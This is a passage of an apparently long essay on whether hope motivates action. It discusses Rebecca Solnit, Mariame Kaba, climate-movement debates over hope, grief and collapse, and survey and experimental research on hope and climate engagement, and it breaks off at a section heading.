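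Solnit's 2026 sequel to *Hope in the Dark*, *The Beginning Comes After the End*, is about social change since 1960 and leans toward certainty. According to Margins' synopsis, she argues that change "is not a possibility, it is an inevitability", and that its nature depends on who takes part. This is consistent with her earlier argument, since inevitable change can be for the worse. The Publishers Weekly review, which calls the book "ardent yet repetitive", reports a more cheerful thesis, that social progress is continuing but people stop seeing it once they forget where it began.

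Solnit's 2026 writing about AI is mostly about power and pollution. The summary of *What technology takes from us* (2026), an essay for The Guardian, describes collective effort as a way out of the isolated life that Silicon Valley offers. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026), Solnit wrote that her climate colleagues had responded that there was no need to wonder whether AI might destroy the world when data centres were already burning so much gas. Two months later, in *Tech Kings vs. No Kings* (2026), she wrote that AI people seem to like the idea of danger in an "exciting yet-to-be-realized sci-fi movie way".

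The emissions are real, but they don't affect whether Coxon is right. "Could kill us all" is a warning under Solnit's own distinction between warnings and prophecies. It leaves room to act, so it seems to be the kind of statement she asks people to take seriously.

### Hope as a discipline

In the 2024 essay, Solnit credits the idea that hope is a discipline to Mariame Kaba, an American organiser who wants to abolish prisons. Kaba explained the phrase in late 2017 on the Beyond Prisons podcast, in the episode *Hope Is A Discipline feat. Mariame Kaba*. She had heard it many years earlier from a nun, who was talking about living in this world instead of escaping in thought to the next. The nun meant a grounded hope that people practise all the time, and Kaba adopted it as a philosophy of living.

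For Kaba, hope is a way of behaving every day, not an emotion or optimism, and it doesn't rule out sadness or anger. She trusts people until they prove untrustworthy. She doesn't expect to live to see the outcome, so she doesn't judge her work by whether the movement is winning. It is enough for her if the work matters to one or two people. "Your timeline is not the timeline on which movements occur," she tells young organisers. She is scornful of self-care and wants care to be collective. When someone is too ill to cook, for example, a group draws up a list and brings food every day that week.

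Kaba gives an example in the same interview. In 2016 a 14-year-old girl in Ohio killed her father after years of abuse, and prosecutors considered trying her as an adult, which could have meant 25 years to life. Kaba and others contacted the family, publicised the case and helped with the costs, including almost $20,000 for a month-long mental health evaluation. The prosecutors kept the case in the juvenile system, and the girl accepted a deal that meant a couple more months in detention and six months in a mental health facility. Kaba considers such a facility another kind of jail, but she supported the family's decision and said the girl was doing much better there than in detention.

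Solnit offers people who have withdrawn from activism a reason to start, while Kaba offers a rule for people who are already organizing. They can follow it without first settling any question about the future, and even on days when they feel no hope. In this respect it resembles active hope, but it involves much less examination of one's feelings. Kaba thinks too much "internal reflection" is bad for people and that they should test their ideas in the world, with others.

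Kaba is less careful than Solnit about evidence. She approves of the evangelical writer Jim Wallis's saying that hope is believing in spite of the evidence and then watching the evidence change, and she says she believes "that we're going to win". The daily practice requires neither belief. Someone could visit the prison and cook for the sick while thinking that prisons will probably last another thousand years. But organisers can't learn when to change tactics from a discipline practised without regard to the odds, and those who also believe in spite of the evidence can no longer rely on evidence to find out.

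### A litany of victories

Solnit wants activists to recite "a litany, a rosary, a sutra" of their victories. She acknowledges that major movements have failed, but a litany that leaves out the defeats can't show how often people win.

The most moving testimony in Solnit's writing is also the clearest example of the problem. A Cambodian immigrant at a night class in Washington state told Solnit that without hope she would not have struggled, and without struggling she would not have survived Pol Pot. That may well be true of her, but many other people in Cambodia must have hoped and struggled too, and Solnit could not hear from those who died.

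Solnit also counts victories generously. In the 2003 essay she credits the peace movement with probably having averted the saturation bombing of Baghdad, while admitting that "we will likely never know". In *Who Cares?* (December 2026), she says she is hopeful partly because she keeps "the afterglow of victories for a long time", and she is still excited about the Paris Agreement of 2015. She also finds it hopeful that at least 130 countries refused a weak deal at November's climate talks, which collapsed. They may have been right to refuse, but if reaching an agreement and refusing one are both victories, it is hard to see what would count as a defeat. To her credit, she also reports in the same essay that the global temperature reached 2.3°C above the pre-industrial level on 28 November, the highest on record.

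The best defence of the litany is that its purpose is narrow. The activists of 2003 had gone from "we did not stop the war" to "we can't win", and a single victory is enough to refute the second claim. Solnit can also say that the usual sample is biased too, because news outlets favour sudden disasters and have nothing to report when somebody prevents a harm. She once modelled a fundraising letter for a Nevada environmental group on the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, because most of the group's achievements were things that hadn't happened.

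Both points are fair, but combining two biased samples doesn't produce an unbiased one. Lion's Roar's *Why Is Rebecca Solnit Hopeful?* quotes Solnit as writing that studying the record leads us "to expect to be astonished", which is a forecast based on that record. To make such a forecast properly, someone would have to list campaigns before anyone knew the results and follow them all. The people trying to save their hospital did something close to this when they found that 19 of the last 20 hospitals in the same position had closed.

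By Solnit's account, the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes each took about three quarters of a century. They could lose for decades and still win because their goals remained achievable. Activists facing a deadline can't take the same comfort from these examples.

### Confident people who act

Kaba's example is a problem for another part of Solnit's argument, that confidence about the outcome makes people passive. Kaba is sure that her side will win, and she has worked for it for decades. People who despair also act. Solnit admits that even when despair is "realistic as an analysis, many still stand up and resist on principle".

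Solnit could reply that she means a particular kind of confidence. Her optimists think things will be fine without them, while Kaba presumably thinks her side will win because people like her do the work. This reply succeeds, but it changes the argument. The problem with passive optimists is now their belief that the result doesn't depend on what people do, rather than their certainty. A person can hold that belief however likely they think the result is. The result of a coin toss is uncertain, for example, but nobody watching can affect how the coin lands. A bath with the taps running will certainly overflow if everyone ignores it, but anyone in the house can turn them off.

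Solnit has moved in this direction herself. In the DeSmog interview she defines hope as recognising that people are deciding the future "to some extent in the present", and that their actions therefore matter. This is a better foundation for hope than uncertainty, but she then has to show, case by case, that the people she is addressing can change the outcome.

### When the odds are poor

"We don't know what will happen" is true whether a campaign has a 3%, 50% or 97% chance of success. It is a good answer to people who say they will certainly lose, but it does little to answer those who say they will probably lose. Someone who gives a campaign a 3% chance doesn't know how it will end, but she would be wise to bet against it.

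The historian Howard Zinn, whom Solnit quotes in her foreword, writes in The Nation's *The Optimism of Uncertainty* that life is a gamble and that "not to play is to foreclose any chance of winning". The same is true of the lottery, which most people are sensible not to play. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on what the player gives up and how much playing improves the odds.

Suppose that a cause has a chance *p* of success without somebody's work and a chance *q* with it. If success is worth *V*, and the work costs *C* in the same units, the work is worth doing when

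(*q* − *p*) × *V* > *C*.

The formula depends only on the difference between *q* and *p*. If keeping the hospital open is worth 100,000 hours of its neighbours' time, then raising the chance of that by one percentage point is worth 1,000 hours, whether it goes from 3% to 4% or from 50% to 51%. Solnit's conclusion is therefore right to this extent: believing that success is unlikely does not by itself excuse anyone from acting. But the formula can also weigh against acting, because long odds are sometimes a sign that the other side controls the outcome and that more work would change very little.

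Solnit's most useful material for people facing long odds is about partial success. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, hundreds of boat owners went in to rescue people from attics and roofs. They could not rescue everyone, but she says none of them concluded that the effort was futile. Each had a good chance of rescuing someone. A campaign with a 3% chance of complete success may have a much better chance of partial success. This is often true of climate campaigns, because less warming is better than more. The argument doesn't apply when the outcome is all or nothing, such as whether a dam holds or bursts.

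Solnit's point about self-fulfilling prophecies, which Kołakowski had made about Polish despair, still holds when the chance of success is 3%. It gives campaigners a reason to be careful about announcing defeat, but not to privately believe the chance is higher. They can say that the odds are bad and still ask for help.

None of this helps when *q* is practically the same as *p* and there is nothing smaller to save. For that case, Better Catastrophe, a website with a chapter that discusses Solnit's argument, cites the philosopher Kathleen Dean Moore, who advises doing "what's right because it's right". The people Solnit describes as resisting on principle have the same kind of reason to act, which is familiar from Havel, but they would have it just as much if they knew exactly what was going to happen.

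## Climate activists adopt hope and argue over it (2006–2026)

Environmentalists had their own reasons to distrust hope. In *Beyond Hope*, a 2006 essay for the American magazine Orion, the radical activist and writer Derrick Jensen wrote that they were "losing badly, on every front". He wanted them to give up hope altogether because he thought it kept them waiting for somebody else to fix things. In the argument that followed, some people kept the word "hope" and others preferred courage, grief or resolve. They also disagreed about how bad things would get, and often treated these separate questions as one.

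### Giving up hope (2006–2017)

In the essay, most of which is reproduced on the blog How to Save the World, Jensen describes asking an audience to define hope. Together they settled on a longing for "a future condition over which you have no agency". He hopes that his next plane won't crash, because he can do nothing about it, but he doesn't hope that he will eat tomorrow, because he will simply eat. In his view, people who hope that the destruction of nature will stop have put themselves in the same powerless position as a plane passenger. He would rather say that he will do whatever it takes to keep coho salmon from going extinct.

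This definition rules out hoping for something while working for it, so it was bound to make hope look bad. People don't normally use the word that way. A student who has revised all week still hopes to pass, and the mechanic who serviced a plane hopes it lands safely. Jensen's alternative also promises too much. He writes "We make sure salmon survive" in the same essay where he calls environmentalists' best efforts insufficient. He is closer to Havel when he says results matter to activists but don't determine whether they make the effort. He differs from Havel over means, since he is willing to answer violence with violence when other methods fail.

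Jensen's best-known line is "when hope dies, action begins". The blogger who reproduced the essay had read everything Jensen had written and lost hope for civilisation, but at 54 was still "the personification of inaction", which is a small piece of evidence against Jensen's claim.

Paul Kingsnorth, an English environmentalist, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same defeats. In 2009 he and Dougald Hine published a manifesto, *Uncivilisation*, and founded the Dark Mountain Project, a group of writers and artists. The Nation's *Fighting Despair to Fight Climate Change* quotes him saying that every trend environmentalists had fought for fifty years had got worse, and that he could no longer tell his comrades that one more push would save the world. He forecast the fall of civilisation and asked for new stories to live by. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Dark Green*, he advises people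 to withdraw from the fight, do physical work and protect plants and animals in small ways, such as letting a garden run wild.

Even Kingsnorth kept the word "hope", saying he had given up only false hope, according to Sierra Club's *Paul Kingsnorth Ditches False Hope for "Dark Ecology"* (2017). He wrote of finding "the hope beyond hope", and in Grist's *I withdraw* he suggested that the collapse could also offer a new start. In *Eco-Miserabilism and Radical Hope*, the political theorist Thaler (2023) finds the same attitude in the American writer Roy Scranton, who declared in 2015 that "this civilization is already dead". Thaler calls this attitude radical hope, the trust that something good will emerge although nobody can yet picture it.

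This generous reading explains why people who expect ruin still write manifestos, but someone who hopes for nothing in particular has no reason to do one thing rather than another. The Nation's writer, who usually avoided the subject because it brought on "mute despair", objected instead that frightened people tend to look after their own families, so the movement needed a credible source of hope.

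### Courage and collapse (2018)

In March 2018 Kate Marvel, a NASA climate scientist, published a short essay called "We Need Courage, Not Hope, to Face Climate Change". It spread quickly. Green Prophet's *We need courage, not hope, to face climate change* (2018) told everyone to read Marvel's essay at once. BusinessGreen's *Why we all need Marvel's climate courage* was by a reviewer who had already read it three times.

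Marvel used "hope" to mean confidence in a happy ending. She did not have it, because people cannot undo much of the change and their children will live on an unfamiliar planet. She defined courage as the resolve to do well without that confidence, and she wanted people to grieve for what they were losing and keep limiting the damage.

Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, made a far more drastic forecast that July. In *Deep Adaptation*, Bendell (2018) predicted "an inevitable near term social collapse" and asked readers to reconsider their work and lives in light of it. He defined collapse as an uneven end to people's normal ways of finding food, shelter, security, pleasure, identity and meaning. An academic journal had rejected the paper, so he released it through his own institute. By his count, it was downloaded more than half a million times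 in a year.

In the revised edition of 2020, Bendell changed "an inevitable" collapse to "what I believe to be an inevitable" one, and added that the paper does not prove collapse is inevitable. He also writes that people pick a scenario according to the story they are choosing to live with, and that he himself has "chosen to interpret the information as indicating inevitable collapse". This is candid, but it weakens his case, because anyone free to choose a forecast could equally choose an optimistic one.

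Bendell wants professionals to give up the hope of slowing climate change enough to sustain the present civilisation. He offers them four headings to think under:

- **Resilience:** how to keep what people most want to keep.
- **Relinquishment:** what to let go of before it makes matters worse, such as settlements on vulnerable coasts.
- **Restoration:** what to bring back, such as seasonal diets and games that need no electricity.
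- **Reconciliation:** what and whom to make peace with.

He reports that when he invited his students to treat collapse as inevitable, they became more creative, not apathetic. But they were in a supportive group with a teacher who believed collapse was inevitable.

### Grief as a routine in Extinction Rebellion (2018–2019)

Extinction Rebellion drew on Jensen, Macy and Bendell. It launched in London on 31 October 2018, when hundreds of people blocked access to Parliament. It asked the government to tell the truth about the emergency, act on it and set up a citizens' assembly. PESA Agora's *Against deep adaptation (for geo-communism) in critiquing Jem Bendell* (2020) gives one of the group's mottos as "Hope dies, Action begins", which repeats Jensen almost word for word.

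The motto doesn't fit Rupert Read, a philosopher who helped launch the movement. In Read and Alexander's *Extinction Rebellion*, a 2020 collection of his essays, he recalls that its plan gave him "a glimmer of real hope" for the first time in years. He also explains how grief, which people feel for what they love, might lead to protest. Someone who has lost a parent gradually recovers, but climate losses keep coming, so the only way to recover from them is to stop them. This makes sense of what many activists feel. But Read acknowledges that people can also get stuck in depression, and he doesn't show that grieving people are more likely to rebel than to disengage.

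Seagrave (2023), an anthropologist, joined the members' meetings in York in the late summer and autumn of 2019 and went to their large protests in Manchester and London. *Protest in the Face of Catastrophe* describes what the members did with their grief. They called their efforts to look after one another and speak openly about their feelings "regenerative culture". They talked a lot about burnout, by which they meant both overwork and a kind of overexposure to bad news.

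Many of them went to Macy's workshops, run by outside facilitators. At one in York, 15 people met for five hours on a Sunday. In the part about grief, they stood in pairs while the facilitators read out losses, including the Amazon rainforest and murdered activists. Some cried or hugged. Between exercises they did breathing practice, and at the end they helped each other write to-do lists.

Seagrave noticed more relief than determination at the workshop, and hardly anyone talked afterwards about how it related to the campaign. He thinks this may be why it helped, because it gave tired people a few hours off from being activists. He also describes a cycle in which members cultivate their sensitivity to catastrophe, wear themselves out, and then recover by contemplating why they care so much. He could not tell whether the workshop had permanently changed anyone's outlook.

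The movement also grieved in public. On 12 October 2019, members held a funeral march down Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street. They carried coffins and handmade skeletons behind a silent "red brigade" in scarlet robes and white make-up. They wanted bystanders to feel responsible for what was coming.

People who grieved together sometimes expected very different futures. Luke, a veteran campaigner, thought humans were bound for extinction. He called hope "hopeium" and joked that if he had any left, it was for heat-loving bacteria. Yet he kept taking part, because his aim was now to leave a habitable planet for whatever organisms come next. Emily, a student, thought followers of Deep Adaptation sensationalised the science. She considered their position a privileged form of surrender that did nothing for people in poorer countries already living through disasters.

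### Panic, pretending and stubborn optimism (2019–2020)

In January 2019, Greta Thunberg, then 16, told the World Economic Forum in Davos, "I don't want you to be hopeful. I want you to panic." She was rejecting the hope that adults expressed instead of cutting emissions. She asked them to act as if their house was on fire, which is a conditional forecast, because people can still put out a fire. Thaler remarks that for writers like Scranton, the house is already a heap of ash. In a Stockholm talk a few months before Davos, Thunberg had said that people do need hope, but need action more, and that they will find hope everywhere once they start to act.

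In "What If We Stopped Pretending?", a September 2019 essay for The New Yorker, the American novelist Jonathan Franzen argued that human psychology and politics made it unrealistic to expect the world to stay below 2°C of warming, which he treated as a point of no return. His guess about politics was reasonable, but many climate scientists objected to the point of no return, because the damage grows with the warming both below and above 2°C. Franzen wanted readers to accept that disaster was coming and to hope for smaller things nearby, such as the survival of a threatened species or a community garden. Like his critics, he also wanted people to keep cutting emissions.

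Christiana Figueres, the Costa Rican diplomat who led the United Nations climate talks that produced the Paris Agreement, kept the word "optimism". When she took the job in 2010, a journalist asked whether a global agreement was possible, and by her account she answered, "Not in my lifetime." She then decided that nobody could lead negotiations while believing that. In *The Future We Choose* (2020), written with Tom Rivett-Carnac, she calls the alternative "stubborn optimism", and asks people to adopt it before there is any sign of success and to halve emissions within ten years. She means an attitude that people choose and that leads them to act, which is much closer to hope as a practice than to ordinary optimism.

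She sometimes overstates what belief can do. 3BL Media's *How Do You Keep Hope Amid the Climate Crisis?* reports that her picture of a good future ends with the lesson that "we were only ever as doomed as we believed". Carbon dioxide traps the same amount of heat whatever anyone believes. But the line is partly true of negotiations, because a government is more likely to sign an agreement if it expects others to sign too.

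### The 2020 rebuttal of Deep Adaptation

In July 2020 *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*, by three members of the climate movement, set out to show that Bendell was wrong (Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt, 2020). They agreed with him about a good deal. They thought the emergency justified mass civil disobedience, and that some form of societal collapse was plausible if governments didn't make enormous efforts. But they denied that collapse was inevitable, and warned that people who believed it was would lose their resolve.

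Much of their case concerns Arctic sea ice. Ice reflects sunlight and dark water absorbs it, so melting leads to more warming. Bendell had relied on Peter Wadhams, a scientist who expected an ice-free Arctic summer very soon and thought this would increase the warming from carbon dioxide by half, or about 0.4°C. Nicholas and colleagues replied that the ice was still lasting through the summer two years after Wadhams's date, and that losing it in summer would add only about 0.15°C.

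They also addressed methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that lies frozen under the seabed. According to a 2003 hypothesis, warming could release huge quantities of it within a few years. Later reviews found this unlikely during this century, partly because microbes digest much of the gas before it reaches the air. Bendell had cited a blog, Arctic News, for recent measurements. The blog had once extended a curve to predict 20°C of global warming by 2040.

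Bendell replied in openDemocracy's *Criticise Deep Adaptation?* that the three had misrepresented him 26 times. In particular, he said he had not argued against cutting emissions, and that his paper had called that work "more critical than ever". This is a fair defence of his paper, but a Facebook group for his followers discouraged any talk of cutting emissions. In *Staying Curious During Collapse*, Bendell later pointed out that the lead author had been affiliated with the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and argued that the nuclear industry gains when people ignore the more alarming climate science. That may be true, but it is irrelevant to the question of how much heat open water absorbs.

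In *Deep Adaptation and its critics* (2020), a scholar of religion considers Deep Adaptation a spiritual movement and thinks that arguing over evidence can miss its point. But people had changed their life plans because of a rather vague forecast. Nicholas and colleagues took its "near-term" to mean the next few decades, while Seagrave took it to mean the next ten years.

The rebuttal removes Bendell's main published reasons for calling collapse inevitable. It doesn't show that collapse is unlikely, because failed harvests or wars could cause it without runaway warming. Bendell says his conclusion also rests on social and political factors, but he had not published that analysis when he revised the paper.

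### What an honest climate forecast looks like

The United Nations Environment Programme publishes a yearly comparison of what governments are doing with what they promised. In November 2025 it projected about 2.8°C of warming above pre-industrial levels this century under the policies then in force, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carried out all their pledges. Warming has about a 66% chance of staying below the projected level in each scenario.

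A year earlier, the figures were 3.1°C for policies and 2.6 to 2.8°C for pledges. The agency said that changes in its methods accounted for a tenth of a degree of the improvement, and that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another tenth.

A forecast of this kind depends on what people do, and it comes with a stated chance of being too low. It doesn't support the expectation that warming will stay below 1.5°C, a level the agency thought the world would very likely pass within a decade. It also doesn't cover whether societies will collapse at 2.8°C, which depends on harvests, governments and wars. Nobody has a well-tested way to forecast that.

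Every tenth of a degree counts because warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gave a best estimate of 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes. A tenth of a degree therefore corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes, or five to six years of emissions at about 40 billion tonnes a year. Each tonne causes about as much warming after the world passes 1.5°C as before.

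Damage also rises with each tenth of a degree. According to the IPCC, a very hot spell that used to come about once a decade comes about four times a decade at 1.5°C of warming and five to six times at 2°C. Each tenth of a degree also raises the chance of crossing a threshold whose exact location is unknown, such as the one for losing the West Antarctic ice sheet. A campaigner who is almost certain that the world will miss the 1.5°C target can therefore still have good reason to fight for 2.3°C instead of 2.4°C.

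### Other words for the same thing (2024–2026)

More recent writers have mostly accepted that some climate damage is unavoidable, and have argued about what to call the attitude that keeps people working. Ayana Elizabeth Johnson, an American marine biologist, told readers of her newsletter that hope "feels flimsy as motivation for climate action", a subject she had already written about in *What If We Get It Right?* (2024). She doesn't estimate the odds of success. She advises readers to look for work that needs doing, that they are good at and that they love, because miserable people burn out.

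Marvel passed on that advice in November 2025, in Atmos' podcast episode *Kate Marvel Will Change How You Feel About Planet Earth*. She said she doesn't necessarily need hope, because asking whether she hopes people can fix the climate is like asking whether she hopes to clean her bathroom. "Just clean your bathroom," she said. Her point is that people already know where the emissions come from and have most of the tools to stop them. A moment later she said that having the solutions "gives me hope". The comparison has the same weakness as Jensen's remark about eating tomorrow, since anyone can clean a bathroom alone, but fixing the climate requires overcoming opposition from oil companies.

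The American activist and journalist Wen Stephenson gave up the word "hope" because he needed something sturdier. Discussing his book *Learning to Live in the Dark* (2025) with Drilled, a climate news outlet, he called hope abstract and resolve "visceral". He thinks the world has all but lost the 1.5°C target and has to live with catastrophe, and he wants a mass movement of the left that could mount something like a general strike. He also speaks of his despair, meaning a feeling he has worked through with other people and a therapist, but he hasn't given up. He said that he and people who hold to a deeper kind of hope are "probably talking about the same exact thing".

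The philosopher Mara van der Lugt instead combines hope with pessimism. In passages from *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025) that appear in The Irish Times' *Forget hope. Be a hopeful pessimist instead*, she says that the future is uncertain, so it could get better as well as worse. She asks people to strive for change while expecting nothing from their efforts except the knowledge that they have done what morality required.

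*I Want a Better Catastrophe* summarises a classification by the psychologist Per Espen Stoknes that makes sense of much of this disagreement. Passive hope is trust that things will work out by themselves, and heroic hope is trust that human ingenuity will win. Both last only if results are good. Stoic hope is trust that people can cope with whatever comes. Grounded hope means making every effort even when things look hopeless, because of one's character and calling.

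Most writers who reject hope reject the passive kind, and sometimes the heroic kind. Marvel's courage and Stephenson's resolve are very close to grounded hope, and so is Solnit's hope, which by 2024 meant a promise to keep showing up. All three would tell someone to work with others to limit warming, whatever the chance of complete success. Jensen, who is ready to use violence, and Kingsnorth, who withdrew to rural Ireland, are real exceptions because they recommend different conduct.

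### Whether to prevent or adapt

Whichever of these words they use, writers disagree about whether collapse can still be prevented. Scranton and Bendell say it can't, and Nicholas and colleagues say it can. Read is somewhere in between. He describes three possible futures: a final collapse, a new civilisation that grows out of the wreckage of this one, and a transformation in time to avoid collapse. He considers the third, Extinction Rebellion's aim, by far the least likely. But he rejects Bendell's word "inevitable" and recommends Deep Adaptation as "an insurance policy".

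Almost everyone in the dispute wants both to cut emissions and to prepare for damage. Nicholas and colleagues say that even the fastest cuts must come with major efforts to adapt, because the seas will keep rising past 2100. But time and money spent on one can't be spent on the other, and people who expect collapse prepare for different things. Ordinary adaptation means drains, irrigation and flood defences, which usually need a working government to pay for them. People who expect the government to fail would do better to learn to grow food and get to know their neighbours.

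How much to put into Read's insurance therefore depends on the odds of collapse. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% should prepare less than someone who thinks it is 90%. Neither has a reason to stop cutting emissions unless they also think cuts would make no difference to the chance of collapse or to how bad things get.

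## What studies found about hope and climate action (2012–2026)

Jensen thought hope kept people waiting, Thunberg said people would find hope once they acted, and Solnit considered it a basis for action. Psychologists have tested claims like these, mostly with questionnaires and short messages. Nearly all of their studies test a hopeful feeling or message, whereas hope as a practice is a way of behaving. Only one set of 35 interviews examines that practice directly, though a study that followed young activists for a year is also somewhat relevant.

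### Constructive hope and hope based on denial

In a 2012 paper, the Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala asked whether young people's hope about climate change goes with greener behaviour or is only illusory optimism. She distinguished constructive hope, which rests on seeing what people can do, from hope based on denial, which rests on playing the problem down. The Swedish high school students who reported hope based on denial said they did less for the climate in their private lives. NAAEE's *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues* summarises the paper for environmental educators.

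*Hope in the Face of Climate Change* (Ojala, 2015), a later survey of Swedish high school students, found that those with more constructive hope were more engaged. They were also more likely to say their teachers respected students' negative feelings about social problems and talked about solutions. Macy would have expected this, but the result relies on students' descriptions of their own teachers, and engaged students may notice such teachers more.

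Marlon and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2019 and added two kinds of doubt. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) gives examples of the statements they used:

- **Constructive hope:** "humanity will rise to the occasion".
- **False hope:** there is no need to worry, because nature will take care of it.
- **Constructive doubt:** "most people are unwilling to take individual action".
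- **Fatalistic doubt:** humans can't affect climate change, because "you can't fight Mother Nature".

Researchers asked a nationally representative sample of American adults how likely they were to contact officials or sign petitions, and whether they supported policies such as regulating carbon emissions. People with constructive hope or constructive doubt were more willing to take these actions and support these policies. People with false hope or fatalistic doubt were less willing.

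The scale for constructive hope partly measures optimism, because it includes a forecast, "Humanity will rise to the occasion." Constructive doubt is a pessimistic forecast about other people, yet it was also associated with more willingness to act. People with false hope and people with fatalistic doubt expect opposite outcomes, but both think the outcome doesn't depend on what people do. This fits the revised version of Solnit's argument, in which people become passive because they think their actions make no difference, not because they are confident about the result.

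None of these surveys can show that hope causes action, because each measured both at the same time. The result for false hope is also of limited use, because someone who thinks nature will solve the problem has no reason to sign a petition about it, however hopeful they are by temperament.

### What 46 studies add up to

Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope*, combined the results of 46 studies from 38 publications. "Hopium", a word Luke of Extinction Rebellion also used, means hope that acts like a sedative. The researchers defined climate engagement broadly, to include saving energy at home, contacting politicians, supporting climate policies, looking for information and, in two studies of farmers, adapting to a drier climate.

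In the 39 studies that measured both hope and engagement, the average correlation was 0.18. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. Squaring the figure shows that differences in hope account for about 3% of the differences in engagement. But the correlation depended a great deal on what people were hopeful about:

| What people were hopeful about | Studies | Correlation with engagement |
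|---|---|---|
| The problem being minor or solving itself | 5 | −0.40 |
| Climate change in general | 9 | 0.13 |
| Life in general | 3 | 0.20 |
| A message they had just read or watched | 9 | 0.25 |
| A goal or solution | 13 | 0.26 |
| Actions they could take, alone or with others | 7 | 0.40 |

Much of the conflict between studies arises because researchers use "hope" to describe answers to different questions. Some ask people how hopeful they feel about climate change and leave them to decide what that means. Others ask whether people are hopeful about things they could do themselves, which is close to asking whether they believe in their own power. Geiger and colleagues compared studies that measured hope as a feeling with studies that measured it as a way of thinking, and found no clear difference.

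Of the six correlations, the one for actions (0.40) is the closest to hope as a practice. It could arise because people who already go to meetings have reason to feel hopeful about them. The purely correlational studies each questioned people only once, so none can show whether the hope or the action came first.

Van Zomeren, Pauls and Cohen-Chen (2019), in *Is hope good for motivating collective action*, ran three studies that asked American online workers what they intended to do about the climate. Hopeful people intended to do more, but this link disappeared or even reversed once the researchers took account of efficacy, the belief that action can make a difference. Efficacy may therefore lead people to act and also make them hopeful, without the hope adding anything.

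Geiger and colleagues limit their conclusions to climate change. Many of the outcomes they counted, such as taking the bus or eating less meat, have no obvious counterpart for someone worried about AI. Only one of the 46 studies sampled climate activists, who belonged to Extinction Rebellion. The rest mostly sampled students or members of the public, who tend to be somewhat concerned and not very active.

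### Hope at poor odds

Simon Bury, an Australian psychologist, studied hope among people who think they will probably fail, starting with football supporters. In *The Psychology of Hope* (Bury, 2017), supporters of clubs near the bottom of the league rated their hope of winning higher than their optimism. Supporters of the top clubs rated hope and optimism equally, and often told him they were the same thing.

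He then recruited 155 Australians through online advertisements for a survey on climate change. He dropped nine who denied that the climate was changing or that humans had any part in it. The rest estimated how likely it was, from 0 to 100%, that Australians' actions would help to slow climate change. They also rated how hopeful and how optimistic they were about this from 1 to 7. The averages were 35% for likelihood, 4.6 for hope and 3.3 for optimism.

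Optimism rose in a straight line with the estimated chance of success. Hope rose steeply as soon as success seemed possible at all, levelled off in the middle and rose again near the top. Bury found the same shape when he asked about Australia's target of cutting emissions by 5% by 2020. On average, people gave that target a 31% chance. Philosophers who hold the standard account would expect something like the steep rise at the start, since they think a person who wants an outcome can hope for it as long as it is possible.

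He also asked people questions such as whether they supported a carbon price and would spend $10,000 on solar panels. For the first outcome, their answers had a correlation of 0.54 with hope, 0.36 with optimism and 0.31 with the estimated chance. After he allowed for people's estimates and how much they cared, hope explained a further 6% of the differences in their answers, while optimism did not reliably explain any more. How much they cared was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.63.

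This is the best evidence that ordinary people's level of hope can differ from how likely they think success is. It is weaker evidence about action, because saying yes to solar panels in a survey takes no effort, and Bury acknowledges that the data can't show cause. *Against the odds* (Bury, Wenzel and Woodyatt, 2019), the published version of the research, includes a second study in which hope and support for climate action rose together at low odds, but only among people who were strongly invested in the outcome.

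Caring about a result could also have led people to overestimate how likely it was. Bury found almost no sign of this in the football study and another about an election, where the correlations between caring and estimated likelihood were 0.12 and 0.01. For the climate, the correlation was 0.24 on the question about Australians' actions and 0.11 on the emissions target. The average estimate of 35% is also well above the 3% or 5% at which the argument about hope becomes hard.

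### Hopeful messages and gloomy ones

Experiments are better at showing cause, because researchers decide at random who sees which message. In 2014 global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested whether such news would motivate people. In the main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. The optimistic message made readers feel less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help cut emissions than the pessimistic one did. It did not increase their sense that they could make a difference, although Hornsey and Fielding had thought it might.

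Comparing the optimistic message with the pessimistic one can't show whether good news made people complacent or bad news motivated them. The optimistic message also reported that emissions had stopped growing, so a reader could reasonably conclude that somebody was already dealing with the problem. This offers a very different kind of hope from a message that tells people what they could do next.

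Geiger and colleagues combined experiments with 33 attempts to raise hope and found a very small average benefit for engagement, of 0.08 standard deviations. If that were the true effect, the average person who got a hopeful message would be more engaged than about 53% of the people who didn't, instead of 50%. Twelve of the messages said that society could deal with climate change, and they had no reliable effect. Two told readers how they personally could contribute, and their effect was somewhat larger, at 0.18, but that could still be due to chance.

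Two longer programmes, one that trained environmental educators and one that took people through a climate simulation, had a much larger effect of 0.49. They seem closer to a practice than any message does. But neither had a control group. The researchers only compared participants before and after, so nobody knows how much would have changed without the programmes. The research on Macy's workshops has the same weakness.

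If hope is what makes the messages work, those that raise hope most should also raise engagement most. Geiger and colleagues found this pattern, but it disappeared when they left out a single study. They also cite an experiment by Armbruster, Manchanda and Vo with Canadian university students, in which the most effective message combined a warning about the consequences of inaction with a reason to think that action works. A more positive version made the students more hopeful but persuaded fewer of them to support climate policies.

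*Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested short videos filmed like selfies. Positive videos made teenagers more hopeful and gave them a stronger sense that they could do something. Those who saw a video unrelated to the climate ended up notably less hopeful. The researchers suggest that even a pessimistic video may be better than ignoring the subject. The trial shows that a video can change how teenagers feel, but it does not show whether a video can change what they do a month later.

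### Sharing gloom and planting trees

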